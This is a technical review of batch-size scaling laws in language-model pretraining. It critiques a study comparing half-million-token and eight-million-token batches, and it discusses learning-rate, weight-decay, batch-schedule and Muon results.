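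This weakens one objection to the earlier laws, that researchers fitted them only to small batches. For any amount of data, the optimal batch size should count as small by the noise-scale criterion as long as it stays below the critical size. For 10 trillion tokens of data, Bergsma and colleagues' laws give an optimal batch size of 6 million tokens and a critical size of at least 70 million. A study that found the true optimum at that scale would still have fitted its law to small batches.

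## The comparison of half-million-token and eight-million-token batches

Bingrui Li and colleagues used the noise scale to label one batch size small and another large, then trained the same model with each and compared the losses. If the optimal batch size grows with the dataset, the large batch should give the lower loss once there is enough data. In their experiment, published in September 2025, it never did, and they concluded that the published laws may not hold for large batches.

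### Two batch sizes with 25 settings each

The model has 164 million parameters, small enough to train many times. It was trained on up to about 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of varied text. That is about 600 tokens per parameter, 30 times the ratio usually considered most compute-efficient.

The batches held 512 and 8,192 sequences of 1,024 tokens. For each batch size, they tried five learning rates, from 0.00024 to 0.0039, with each of five weight decay coefficients, from 0.025 to 0.4. They then compared the two batch sizes in four steps:

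1. For a given amount of data, train with the different combinations of learning rate and weight decay, lowering the learning rate to zero over the last 5 billion tokens.
2. Fit a quadratic surface to the final validation losses, with learning rate and weight decay as the two variables.
3. Take the lowest point of the surface as the best loss for that batch size and amount of data.
4. Repeat this for other amounts of data, and fit a curve of the form E + c·D^(−β) to the best losses.

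This gives one curve of best loss against data for each batch size. The curve for 8,192 sequences stayed above the curve for 512 at every amount of data tested.

A strength of this comparison is that it tuned the learning rate and weight decay jointly. A large batch often needs different values of both, so tuning only one could make it look worse than it is, but that is unlikely to explain the result here. Houyi Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate but kept the weight decay at 0.1, while Bergsma and colleagues mostly tuned the weight decay alone.

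The two batch sizes do lead to very different runs, though, because the schedule is set in tokens.

| | 512 sequences | 8,192 sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per batch | 0.52 million | 8.4 million |
| Steps in 100 billion tokens | 191,000 | 11,900 |
| Steps in the warmup (1 billion tokens) | 1,900 | 120 |
| Steps in the final decay (5 billion tokens) | 9,500 | 600 |

### The argument against the published laws

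Bingrui Li and colleagues name three studies whose laws say that the optimal batch grows with dataset size: those of Houyi Li, Bergsma and Shuai and their colleagues. They treat their result as a failure of these laws and offer an explanation with two premises:

- The earlier studies fitted their laws to batches of less than about 2 million tokens.
- A batch of 2 million tokens is still small by the noise-scale criterion.

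They infer from these that rules derived from small batches may not apply to large ones. They call this a suspicion when they argue for it, but in their introduction they state more definitely that the law "cannot generalize to a large BS" (batch size).

The second premise may well be true, but even correctly located optima would normally count as small by this criterion. So the argument depends mainly on the first premise and on whether the laws failed at all.

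### How large the earlier batches were

Bingrui Li and colleagues cite plots of the best batch sizes in the earlier papers as evidence for the first premise. The larger batches that performed worse in the same sweeps are also evidence, because they put an upper limit on the optimal batch size.

Bergsma and colleagues had already published nearly the same comparison, in their sweep of the 610-million-parameter model on 12.1 billion tokens.

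| Sequences | Tokens per batch | Steps | Final loss | Loss above the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 252 | 0.52 million | 23,400 | 2.563 | 0 |
| 504 | 1.0 million | 11,700 | 2.570 | 0.007 |
| 1,008 | 2.1 million | 5,900 | 2.592 | 0.029 |
| 2,016 | 4.1 million | 2,900 | 2.637 | 0.074 |
| 4,032 | 8.3 million | 1,500 | 2.733 | 0.170 |
| 8,064 | 16.5 million | 730 | 2.891 | 0.328 |

The batches of 252 and 4,032 sequences in this sweep contain almost the same numbers of tokens as the two in the later experiment, and the smaller one did better by 0.170. The sweep is part of the evidence for the law that the optimal batch grows as D^0.383, so a better result with half a million tokens than with 8 million can't by itself contradict that law.

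This sweep used about an eighth as much data as the later experiment, but Bergsma and colleagues' two 3.3-billion-parameter runs give some evidence at 100 billion tokens. The run with a batch of 8.3 million tokens needed 30% more data than the one with 4.1 million to reach almost the same loss, so the smaller batch would have reached a lower loss with equal data. The 8.3-million run had nearly the same batch size and amount of data as Bingrui Li and colleagues' large-batch runs, but its model was 20 times as large. Neither run used a half-million-token batch, but the results suggest that 8.3 million tokens is also above the optimum with this much data.

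The first premise is closer to the truth for Step Law, since the largest batch Houyi Li and colleagues tried was 4.2 million tokens, half the size of the large one here. Schaipp found that the best combination of batch size and learning rate was not at the edge of the grid in most of these sweeps, so the upper limit on batch size probably didn't lower the fitted optima. Still, the sweeps provide no direct evidence about batches of 8 million tokens.

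Shuai and colleagues' law has other problems, but they did test large batches, up to 32 million tokens.

So nobody had found an optimum above a few million tokens, but all three studies had tried batches above 2 million.

### When the larger batch should win

A law in which the optimal batch size grows with the dataset does not imply that a batch of 8 million tokens should outperform one of half a million at 100 billion training tokens. None of the papers includes a calculation of the dataset size at which it should, but the calculation is short.

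For 100 billion training tokens, Step Law puts the best batch size at 1.1 million tokens, and Bergsma and colleagues' law puts it at 1.0 million. By either estimate, a batch of 0.52 million tokens is about 2 times too small and one of 8.4 million is about 8 times too large. Both laws therefore correctly predict that the smaller batch does better.

To find where the order reverses, suppose that the loss depends only on the factor by which a batch misses the optimum, whether it is too large or too small. In other words, the loss is symmetric around the optimum on a logarithmic scale. Two batches then tie when the optimum is their geometric mean:

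√(524,288 · 8,388,608) = 2,097,152 tokens.

Step Law gives this optimum when 0.58·D^0.571 = 2,097,152. Solving for D gives

D = (2,097,152/0.58)^(1/0.571) ≈ 3.1·10^11,

or about 310 billion tokens. The same calculation for the other laws gives the following results. For laws that depend on model size, the table uses 164 million parameters.

| Law | Optimum at 100 billion tokens | Data at which 8.4 million overtakes 0.52 million |
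| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuai, fixed data | 2.6 million | 44 billion |
| Step Law | 1.1 million | 310 billion |
| Power Lines | 1.0 million | 650 billion |
| DeepSeek, original law in computation | 1.0 million | 930 billion |
| OpenEuroLLM | 0.7 million | 1 trillion |

Four of the five laws predict no reversal until the dataset is at least three times as large as the experiment's. The fifth, from Shuai and colleagues, predicts one at 44 billion tokens, well within the range tested. The experiment is only mild evidence against that law, because the law's optimal batch size at 100 billion tokens of data is 2.6 million tokens, close to the tie point of 2.1 million. A small error in either the law or the symmetry assumption could change the predicted winner.

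These token counts for the reversal are rough. Schaipp's two direct fits to the Step Law runs put it at about 240 billion tokens with the largest datasets included and about 630 billion without them, but both are well above 100 billion.

### Checking the symmetry assumption

Assuming symmetry is reasonable for moderate errors in batch size. For the 610-million-parameter sweep, Bergsma and colleagues' law gives an optimum of about 223 sequences. A batch of 63, too small by a factor of 3.5, raised the loss by 0.016, while a batch of 1,008, too large by a factor of 4.5, raised it by 0.029. Allowing for the different distances, the large side is only a little steeper. The loss rises faster farther out, with an increase of 0.170 at 4,032 sequences. If the same is true with more data, assuming symmetry slightly understates the large batch's loss, and the real reversal would come later than the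 table shows.

The three-term law provides a check that doesn't need the assumption, because it predicts the loss at any batch size. The version that Schaipp fitted to the Step Law runs predicts equal loss for the two batches at about 300 billion tokens, close to the 310 billion above. The version fitted to the OpenEuroLLM runs gives about 330 billion. Both fits used batches of at most 4.2 million tokens, so applying them to a batch of 8.4 million means extrapolating by a factor of two, which is the kind of extrapolation that Bingrui Li and colleagues distrust.

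Bergsma and colleagues' sweep can test the three-term law's predictions, at least at one dataset size. For 12.1 billion tokens, the law's first version predicts that loss is 0.20 higher with batches of 4,032 sequences (about 8 million tokens) than with batches of 252 (about half a million), and its second version predicts 0.12. The measured difference was 0.170. The agreement may be partly luck, because the sweep used different text and tuning from the runs used to fit the law, and the law is not very accurate in general. But the result gives no sign that loss behaves in some new way at batch sizes between 4 and 8 million tokens.

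At 100 billion tokens, the two versions predict that the gap shrinks to about 0.055 and 0.04. How fast the gap closes is a much better test of the laws than which batch wins. If the optimal batch didn't grow with data, the half-million-token batch could also win at every dataset size, so a win up to 100 billion tokens is consistent with both a growing optimum and a constant one. Bingrui Li and colleagues base their argument only on which curve is lower.

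### The same result in terms of the critical batch size

The trade-off curve used to define the critical batch size implies that a smaller batch always needs less data to reach a given loss, so a half-million-token batch would beat an 8-million-token one at any dataset size. The result therefore does not count against the laws for the critical batch size either.

These laws predict how far behind the large batch should be. By Bergsma and colleagues' law, which sets the critical batch size at the point where training needs 100% extra data, 8.4 million tokens is almost exactly the critical size for a run on 100 billion tokens. That run should end with the loss that the half-million-token batch reaches after about 53 billion tokens. At 20 billion tokens, the large batch should be proportionally further behind, with the loss that the small batch reaches after about 6 billion.

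In that case, the large-batch run would waste nearly half of its 100 billion tokens but finish in about 12,000 steps, while a small-batch run would need about 100,000 steps to reach the same loss. That might be a good trade for a team with plenty of text and processors.

### Warmup, β2 and model size

Two of the settings that the experiment held constant could have affected the two batches differently.

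The warmup is the more serious problem. It always lasted 1 billion tokens, which is only about 120 steps with the large batch, one-sixteenth as many as with the small batch. Bergsma and colleagues used 10% of each run for warmup, so their 3.3-billion-parameter run with about the same batch size and amount of data had about 1,200 warmup steps. Houyi Li and colleagues always used 2,000. Raising the learning rate too fast can destabilize training or force a lower peak learning rate, and the grid search couldn't correct for this because it didn't vary warmup length.

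It is hard to say how much the short warmup mattered. Bingrui Li and colleagues found that runs that switched from the small batch to the large one did much better than runs that used the large batch throughout. This fits the idea that the large batch hurt training early on, but the short warmup is only one possible reason. Repeating the large-batch runs with a warmup of 1,000 or 2,000 steps would be a simple check.

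AdamW's β2 was 0.95 for both batch sizes, so its running average of squared gradients covered 16 times as many tokens with the large batch as with the small one. Bingrui Li and colleagues mention this as a limitation but argue that it doesn't affect their conclusion, since earlier work had found that a higher β2 helps small batches, and the small batch did better even without one.

Their reasoning is plausible but covers only one of the two batches. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* suggests that retuning might help the large batch too. Its experiments started from settings tuned for a batch of 128,000 tokens and tested 216 rules for adapting them to batches of up to 2 million. The rule that worked best for language models kept the half-life of β2 constant in tokens, which would lower β2 from 0.95 to 0.44 for the 16-fold increase here. However, that study used AdamW only for the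 embeddings, the output layer and a few other parameters, and Muon for the rest. Zhang and colleagues used Adam for the whole model and found that even a reduction of β2 to 0.9 made large batches worse. The evidence that retuning would help at 8 million tokens is therefore weak, and it may well have helped the small batch more.

If so, the biases run in opposite directions, though the size of each is unknown. A longer warmup would favor the large batch and make the reversal come earlier, while a better β2 would probably favor the small batch and delay it.

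Bingrui Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used only a single small model, but this limit matters less. In the published laws, model size has little or no effect on the optimal batch size, and the comparison with the 3.3-billion-parameter model also suggests that the effect is small. Under the OpenEuroLLM law, the optimal batch for a model with 3.3 billion parameters would be about 1.5 times as large as for this one, which is still only about 1.1 million tokens at 100 billion tokens of data.

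The more important limit is that the comparison used only two batch sizes, 16-fold apart, which can't locate an optimum. If the loss is roughly symmetric in log batch size, the smaller batch's lower loss shows only that the optimum is below about 2.1 million tokens at every dataset size tested. The result is useful independent evidence because it comes from different text and more thorough tuning, and it agrees with the estimates of an optimal batch of around 1 million tokens for a dataset of 100 billion.

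### What survives of the challenge

The experiment doesn't show that Step Law or Bergsma and colleagues' law fails, because both predicted the outcome. The warning about extrapolation is a much stronger reason to doubt the laws at large batches. They predict an optimal batch size of 8 million tokens only for datasets far larger than any in the sweeps, and they haven't been tested at that scale, however well they predict results at 100 billion tokens.

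One batch-size law also clearly fails outside its fitting range, despite fitting closely within it. Romanyukov and colleagues' law for very small models explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the best batch size. By that law, a batch of 8.4 million tokens should have overtaken one of 0.52 million at about 31 billion tokens of data, but in Bingrui Li and colleagues' experiment the larger batch didn't overtake the smaller one at that point.

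However, that example doesn't support their suspected explanation, that the laws break down when the batch becomes large relative to the noise scale. The small-model law already fails at 100 billion tokens, where the true optimum is still small relative to the noise scale, so the change in slope must have some other cause.

Bingrui Li and colleagues do not seem to have revised the paper since it appeared, and no one seems to have published a reply to its argument about batch size. Schaipp's study, which came out ten months later and relies heavily on the Step Law runs, doesn't cite the paper.

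The same experiment would be a better test if it included a batch of 1,024 sequences. That would be enough to distinguish a growing optimum from a constant one, without more data or larger batches than it already used. By the calculation above, Bergsma and colleagues' law predicts that the batch of 1,024 overtakes the batch of 512 at about 43 billion tokens, and Step Law predicts about 50 billion. For a batch of 2,048 to overtake the batch of 512, the predictions are about 107 and 91 billion, respectively. If the optimum were constant, the order of the batches would not change.

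Under the two versions of the three-term law, the loss at 100 billion tokens would be only 0.003 to 0.009 lower with a batch of 1,024 than with a batch of 512. When Bergsma and colleagues repeated several runs of their 111-million-parameter model with five random seeds, the standard deviation of the loss was below 0.003. The experiment would therefore need several seeds for each batch size, which is practical with a model of 164 million parameters.

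## Learning rate, weight decay and batch schedules at large batches

A law for the best batch size holds only if the learning rate and weight decay suit every batch size being compared. In the OpenEuroLLM runs of Ajroldi and colleagues, the best batch size at a fixed learning rate η grew as about η^0.555, so doubling the learning rate would raise the best batch size by almost 50%. Retuning for each batch size takes a lot of compute, so teams often use rules that convert the settings for one batch size to another. These rules are well justified for small batches, but the evidence for them is much weaker for batches of several million tokens.

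### The linear and square-root rules

For plain SGD, the usual rule is to raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Two steps at learning rate η, with batch gradients g1 and g2, move the weights by −η·(g1 + g2). If the weights hardly change between the steps, one step on the combined batch uses about the average gradient, (g1 + g2)/2, so it needs a learning rate of 2η to move the weights by the same amount. Krizhevsky first proposed scaling SGD's learning rate with the square root of the batch size, as Zhou and colleagues recount, but later work favored the linear rule.

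Adam needs a different rule because it divides the gradient by its usual size. Take one weight whose gradient has mean μ and standard deviation σ for a single example. With a small batch B, the typical batch gradient is mostly noise, of size σ/√B. After Adam's division, each step has a random part of about η and a useful part of about η·μ·√B/σ. A run on D examples takes D/B steps, which gives

- total progress of about η·D·μ/(σ·√B)
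- total random movement with a variance of about η²·D/B.

Both stay the same if the learning rate η grows as the square root of the batch size B. A batch 16 times as large should then have 4 times the learning rate, compared with 16 times under the linear rule.

Both arguments require a batch well below the noise scale. For SGD, the one-step calculation behind the noise scale gives a best learning rate of η_max/(1 + B_noise/B), which rises linearly with B at first and then levels off. For Adam, normalization limits the whole step to a length of about η, so the useful part of the step can't grow beyond that. Once the gradient is mostly signal, making the same total progress in fewer steps would require η to rise in proportion to B, but the curvature of the loss soon makes such long steps harmful.

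### A learning rate that rises and then falls

In *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling*, Shuaipeng Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) calculated how Adam's best learning rate changes as the batch size approaches the noise scale. For the calculation, they replaced Adam with sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient.

If the gradient of a weight is noisy, its sign is wrong nearly half the time, so the average movement is small. It grows as √B, and so does the expected progress. The cost from curvature has two parts. Every weight moves by η whatever the batch size, so the cost of each weight's own movement is constant. But as the signs become more reliable, the weights move together more consistently, and the cost of their combined movement grows in proportion to B. The best learning rate is proportional to the progress divided by the cost:

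η* ∝ √B/(1 + B/B_noise).

As the batch size B grows, the best learning rate rises as √B at first, peaks at B = B_noise and then falls as 1/√B. The fall depends entirely on interactions between weights. If the curvature along each weight were independent of the others, the best learning rate would rise and then level off.

The table compares this formula with two earlier ones, which Shuaipeng Li and colleagues attribute to McCandlish and colleagues. Each column gives the best learning rate as a fraction of its own maximum.

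| Batch size divided by noise scale | SGD | Adam, earlier formula | Adam, rise and fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/16 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

When the batch size rises from a quarter of the noise scale to four times it, the square-root rule would quadruple the learning rate, while the last column gives the same learning rate at both sizes.

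The formula is an approximation for batches too small to make individual weights' gradients reliable. Shuaipeng Li and colleagues say this covers most practical cases. For larger batches, the best learning rate settles at a constant that may be higher than the peak. Li and colleagues tested the theory on two image classifiers, a small language model and a mixture-of-experts language model with batches of 0.19 to 12 million tokens, and report that the best learning rate clearly declined after its peak.

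The same calculation gives the trade-off between data and steps, so the peak should also mark the critical batch size where training needs twice the minimum data. If so, a team could find it by looking for the batch size that allows the highest learning rate.

### Learning rates measured at large batches

Filatov, Ebert and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test on language models in *Time Transfer*, training models of 32 to 354 million parameters on 1 to 275 billion tokens, with batches from 65,536 to 67 million tokens. For each amount of data, as the batch size B grew, the best learning rate rose roughly as √B and then fell roughly as 1/√B.

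The batch size at the peak grew during training in proportion to D^(1.0 ± 0.2). That is much faster than the D^0.46 to D^0.62 found for the critical batch size in full training runs, so the two quantities may not be the same. The batch size with the lowest loss also grew with the data but stayed below the peak.

A moving peak could explain why researchers disagree about whether more data calls for a higher learning rate, since studies that use different batch sizes could correctly report opposite trends. With 128 times as much data, the best learning rate fell by a factor of four for batches of 0.26 million and 1 million tokens, but rose by up to a factor of four for batches of 17 million and 67 million tokens.

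The experiment by Bingrui Li and colleagues also counts against the square-root rule. For AdamW with a batch of 8,192 sequences, 16 times their smaller batch, the rule predicts a learning rate 4 times as high, but the best learning rate was lower.

The curve of best learning rate against batch size rises and falls symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, so a lower best rate at 8.4 million tokens than at 0.52 million means the peak is below 2.1 million tokens. But in Filatov and colleagues' runs, the peak for this much data was probably at 4 million tokens or more. With a peak at 4 million, the best learning rate would be about 1.5 times as high for the larger batch as for the smaller one.

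Ajroldi and colleagues found no peak. They fitted the best learning rate at fixed batch sizes, and it was still rising at their largest batch, 1,024 sequences or 4.2 million tokens. Around the middle of their range, the fit was approximately

η* ∝ B^0.80·N^(−0.53)·D^(−0.24).

The exponent of 0.80 on batch size is closer to the linear rule (1) than to the square-root rule (0.5), although the fit was less accurate at large batches. At a fixed batch size, the best learning rate falls with dataset size as D^−0.24. The same group found that it rises slightly, as D^0.086, when the batch size is chosen jointly with it. The two results are consistent because the best batch size grows as D^0.460, and substituting this into the formula gives an exponent of −0.24 + 0.80·0.460, or about 0.13, which is also a slight rise.

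Differences in warmup may explain some of the conflict between results at large batches. Ajroldi and colleagues used 2,000 warmup steps for every batch size. Bingrui Li and colleagues set the warmup in tokens, which left about 120 steps for their large batch. Filatov and colleagues used only 524,288 tokens, which is two steps with a batch of 0.26 million tokens and less than one with a batch of a million. A model that reaches its full learning rate almost immediately may tolerate only a low one, so short warmups could be partly responsible for the fall in the best learning rate at large batches. But warmup alone doesn't obviously explain why the peak moves with the amount of data, because Filatov and colleagues used the same warmup throughout. Another possible explanation for the conflict is that the OpenEuroLLM sweeps, which stopped at a batch of 4.2 million tokens, didn't reach the peak.

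Neither rule is a safe way to set the learning rate at a batch size of 8 million tokens until someone repeats the large-batch sweeps with a fixed number of warmup steps. If a large batch does badly with a learning rate set by the square-root rule, the rule may be the cause.

### Weight decay and the number of steps

Weight decay needs adjusting too. Because it multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, the influence of an old update fades over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. A run has D/B steps. As a fraction of the run, AdamW's memory of past updates is therefore

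(1/(ηλ))/(D/B) = B/(ηλD).

Bergsma and colleagues call this the AdamW timescale. For a given model and dataset, they found that the best timescale is the same at different batch sizes. So if the learning rate stays fixed, the weight decay λ must grow in proportion to the batch size.

At a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.1, the memory is 1/(0.002 × 0.1) = 5,000 steps. For the 12.1 billion tokens of Bergsma and colleagues' 610-million-parameter sweep, a batch of 252 sequences gives 23,400 steps, so the memory is 21% of the run. A batch of 4,032 sequences gives only about 1,500 steps, so the memory is more than three times as long as the run. Bringing it back to 21% at the same learning rate would require a weight decay of 1.6.

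Bergsma and colleagues found that the best weight decay grows linearly only up to the critical batch size, the point where training needs 100% extra data to reach the same loss. By their law, this is about 2,100 sequences for this dataset, and two of the eight batch sizes in the sweep are larger. Even with the weight decay tuned separately for each batch size, the loss rose from 2.563 at 252 sequences to 2.891 at 8,064. The sweep tuned only one setting at a time, so tuning the learning rate as well might narrow the gap, but a difference of 0.328 is far too large for a slightly wrong weight decay to explain.

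Bingrui Li and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the limit. Small-batch runs with the same product of learning rate and weight decay eventually had almost the same loss curve, even when their learning rates differed by a factor of eight. Early in training, however, the loss depended on the learning rate but not the weight decay, and in the large-batch runs this remained true for all 100 billion tokens.

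Which pattern appears seems to depend on the number of steps. The large-batch runs took about 12,000 steps in total, not many more than the roughly 9,500 that the small-batch runs took in their first 5 billion tokens. During those tokens, the small-batch runs also followed the learning rate alone. When the product of learning rate and weight decay is 0.0001, a typical value, AdamW's memory is 10,000 steps, so a run of 12,000 steps is barely long enough for weight decay to have its full effect. Runs beyond the critical batch size take few steps almost by definition, which may be why the linear rule stops holding there.

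The practical advice is therefore to tune the learning rate when a run has few steps, and to keep it fixed and tune the weight decay when a run has many. Bingrui Li and colleagues found that the best learning rate hardly changed at either batch size as the data grew, while the best weight decay fell, though less than in inverse proportion to the data. Bergsma and colleagues found the same for weight decay.

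### Growing the batch during training

Because the noise scale and the critical batch size both rise during training, a constant batch size is likely too large early on, which wastes data, or too small later, which wastes steps. Increasing the batch size partway through could avoid both problems.

Merrill and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B. They started with a batch of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens and doubled it at 168 billion and again at 503 billion tokens, when their branching measurements indicated that the critical batch size had doubled. Each time, they multiplied the learning rate by √2. After 608 billion tokens, they lowered the learning rate to zero over another 50 billion. Two control runs used constant batch sizes.

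| Run | Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Loss at 608 billion tokens | Final loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small batch | 4.2 million | 157,000 | 2.606 | 2.549 |
| Growing batch | 4.2, 8.4, then 16.8 million | 89,000 | 2.589 | 2.543 |
| Large batch | 16.8 million | 39,000 | 2.596 | 2.551 |

The growing batch took 43% fewer steps than the small one, which is a useful reduction. It also ended with a slightly lower loss, but the small-batch run had better scores on question-answering tasks and a lower loss on the Pile, so the two runs were closer to a tie than this difference in loss implies.

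The constant large batch of 16.8 million tokens took a quarter as many steps as the small batch of 4.2 million, and its final loss was only 0.002 higher. The three-term law fitted to the Step Law runs predicts a gap of about 0.036. If the loss is symmetric around the optimal batch size on a logarithmic scale, the near tie puts the optimum close to 8 million tokens. For a dataset of 658 billion tokens, Bergsma and colleagues' law gives an optimum of 2.1 million and Step Law gives 3.3 million.

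If the near-tie between the two control runs is real, it is the best evidence so far of an optimum near 8 million tokens, and it suggests that the laws predict batch sizes that are too small. But Merrill and colleagues set the learning rates by the square-root rule and did not tune them. The large batch had twice the learning rate of the small one, and if the small batch's rate was too low, its loss is higher than it would be with a tuned rate. The learning-rate schedule was also designed for a run of 4 trillion tokens. Repeating both runs with a few learning rates each would show whether the near-tie holds.

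Bingrui Li and colleagues made a bigger jump, from 512 sequences to 8,192 after 30 billion tokens, without changing the learning rate or weight decay. This worked much better than using the large batch throughout, and on smaller amounts of data it also beat the small batch. Raising the learning rate by the square-root rule at the switch led to a higher final loss. Merrill and colleagues used the same rule without apparent harm, but they increased the batch size in two modest jumps instead of one 16-fold jump past the noise scale.

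For a run of 100 billion tokens, this schedule takes about 65,600 steps, compared with 11,900 for the constant large batch. The extra steps could explain much of the improvement. The average batch over the run is 1.5 million tokens, close to the optimum of 1.0 to 1.1 million that the fitted laws predict for this much data. The experiment doesn't include the natural control, a constant batch of 1.5 million tokens.

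Zhou and colleagues' comparison is fairer in this respect. They trained a mixture-of-experts model once with a constant batch of 4 million tokens, and once with a batch that grew from 2 million to 4, 5 and then 6 million, changing every 125 billion tokens. Over 500 billion tokens, the growing batch took about 140,000 steps, only 12% more than the constant batch's 125,000. The growing batch had the lower training loss throughout.

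However, they kept the learning rate constant, and using a larger batch late in training reduces noise much as lowering the learning rate does. Some of the gain might therefore disappear once both runs lower their learning rates. In Merrill and colleagues' runs, the growing batch's advantage over the small one shrank from 0.017 to 0.005 when the learning rate fell to zero.

### Late switching

Jinbo Wang, Binghui Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, asked when the batch should grow. Their theory uses the same kind of regression problem as the momentum theory discussed earlier, with plain SGD and a constant learning rate. After T steps, the error above the unavoidable noise is roughly

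T^(−s) + (the sum over all steps of r^(−(2 − 1/a))/b),

where b is the batch size at a step and r is the number of steps since then. The formula leaves out constant factors. As before, s is larger for easier problems, and a describes how quickly the variation in the inputs falls off from one direction to the next.

The first term depends only on the number of steps. The second is noise, mostly from recent steps because the effect of older noise fades as SGD continues. Small batches early in training therefore allow more steps while adding little lasting noise, and large batches are useful mainly near the end.

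If s is larger than 1 − 1/a, the best schedule raises the batch size steadily from the start. If s is smaller, the best schedule keeps the batch size at its minimum for most of training and raises it only in a final phase, which takes up a smaller share of the run as the dataset grows. Language modeling is probably the second case. If its loss falls as D^(−1/3), s is about 1/3, and raising the batch size late is best for any a above 1.5.

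The theory also predicts what Jinbo Wang and colleagues call fast catch-up. If two runs have taken the same number of steps, one with small batches and one with large, they have learned the same amount, and the small-batch run has a higher loss only because of noise. When it switches to the large batch, that noise fades and its loss soon matches the large-batch run's. For example, 100,000 steps with batches of 1,280 sequences use 128 million sequences. Using batches of 640 for the first 80,000 steps and 1,280 for the rest takes 77 million, or 40% less, for nearly the same loss.

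Jinbo Wang and colleagues tested switching the batch size partway through training in dense models of up to 0.5 billion parameters and in mixture-of-experts models of up to 1.1 billion trained on up to 1 trillion tokens. With the amount of data fixed, loss was lowest when they switched after about 70% of the tokens. In the larger runs, switching late also gave lower loss than switching early or keeping the batch size constant.

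Doubling the batch size late in training saves much less time than using the doubled batch from the start. Doubling after 70% of the tokens cuts the number of steps by 15%, compared with 50% for doubling from the start. Merrill and colleagues wanted to shorten the run without raising the loss, so they first doubled the batch after only 26% of the tokens. The late schedule and theirs differ in purpose, as the optimal and critical batch sizes do.

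The 70% figure is less certain for ordinary training, because the theory assumes SGD and the analysis leaves out the falling learning rate that most large runs use at the end. Jinbo Wang and colleagues report preliminary runs with a cosine schedule in which the fast catch-up approximately held. But if the falling learning rate already removes most of the noise at the end, a late increase in batch size can remove less.

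### Why one batch size per dataset may be the wrong target

The laws for the optimal batch size describe the best constant batch size. If the best batch size changes during the run, the best constant size is a compromise between the best sizes for the beginning and the end, and it may not grow with dataset size in the same way as either.

In an extreme case of the late-switching theory, s = 0.4 and a = 2, which favor late growth. The best number of steps is then proportional to the dataset size D, so the average batch size does not grow with D. The largest batch, used at the end, grows as D^0.7. With a thousand times as much data, the average batch stays about the same and the largest becomes 126 times as large, so whether the best batch size grows with data depends on which of the two is meant.

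Merrill and colleagues increased the batch size from 4.2 million to 16.8 million tokens during one run, with an average of 7.4 million (total tokens divided by steps). A law that predicts a single batch size could match the start of this run but be off by a factor of four at the end, so the comparison depends on which batch size is used.

The best batch size also depends on the learning rate, weight decay and warmup length, which shift it by about as much as the fitted laws differ from one another. A law that predicts the loss from the batch size, dataset size and main optimizer settings would be more useful than one that gives only the best batch size. A team could use it to find the best constant batch size, how much a larger batch would raise the loss, or when to switch to a larger batch during training.

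### Batch sizes in open models

The batch sizes developers chose for large models are a possible but uncertain test of the laws at trillions of tokens. The comparison is simple for the OLMo models because Merrill and colleagues give the default settings. OLMo 1B trained on 4 trillion tokens, with a default batch of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens. OLMo 7B has a default batch of 1,024 sequences, and the last checkpoint Merrill and colleagues measured was at about 2 trillion tokens.

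| Model | Training data (tokens) | Default batch (tokens) | Power Lines | OpenEuroLLM | Step Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B | 4 trillion | 2.1 million | 4.2 million | 5.2 million | 9.1 million |
| OLMo 7B | 2 trillion | 4.2 million | 3.2 million | 5.0 million | 6.1 million |

The default batch size for OLMo 7B lies between the predictions. The default for OLMo 1B is half the smallest prediction and less than a quarter of the largest, even though the 1B model trained on more text. If Step Law is right, OLMo 1B would have done slightly better with a much larger batch and finished in far fewer steps.

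The developers of many larger models increased the batch size during training. Jinbo Wang and colleagues list Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-01 and GLM-4.5 as examples. Comparing any of these models with a fitted law requires choosing the initial, average or final batch size, and the laws don't specify which to use.

Even a close match would be weak evidence, because batch size is often set by hardware limits. In ordinary parallel training, each group of processors that holds a copy of the model needs at least one sequence per step. With 4,096 such groups and sequences of 4,096 tokens, the batch must be at least 16.8 million tokens. Ajroldi and colleagues note that developers often choose the batch size that gives the highest throughput, and that the optimal batches from their own law may be too small to use modern processors fully.

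Software also limits the choice of batch size. Merrill and colleagues used only powers of two, partly because OLMo's code requires the batch size to be divisible by the number of processors. Changing the batch size during a run also means reorganizing how data reach the processors and how the processors communicate, so developers usually allow only a few changes. A large batch size in a technical report may therefore reflect how many processors the developer had, while a small one may just be a default that nobody had a reason to change.

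### Muon at large batches

Nearly all the fitted laws come from runs with AdamW. Several studies suggest that Muon uses large batches more efficiently, in which case those laws would give batch sizes that are too small for models trained with it.

The most detailed comparison of the AdamW and Muon optimizers is *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from Essential AI. It tests them on 500-million-parameter models at 13 batch sizes from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, and on larger models of up to 4 billion parameters. Its main measure is the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number Muon needs. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Muon needed fewer tokens at every batch size. As the batch grew, the ratio generally rose for the higher target losses and at least held steady for the lower ones. *Muon* (2025) also found that the ratio increases with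 batch size.

The ratio of AdamW's token use to Muon's must rise with batch size to show that Muon has a larger critical batch size. Suppose AdamW needs 10 billion tokens with a small batch and 20 billion with a large one, while Muon needs 5 and 10 billion. Muon uses half the data in both cases, but the large batch doubles the data each optimizer needs, so their critical batch sizes are the same. The evidence for a rising ratio is clearest at the higher losses, which models reach early in training.

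*Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found the opposite trend in a 320-million-parameter model. Muon generally needed fewer steps and less data than AdamW, but its advantage was smaller at the largest batches than at small and moderate ones. Muon's critical batch size was larger with lower momentum.

These studies therefore give good support for Muon's better use of data, but not for a higher limit on its batch size. Better use of data may be enough for a team that wants a shorter run. If Muon reaches the same loss with half the tokens at the same batch size, it also takes half as many steps, whatever its critical batch size is.
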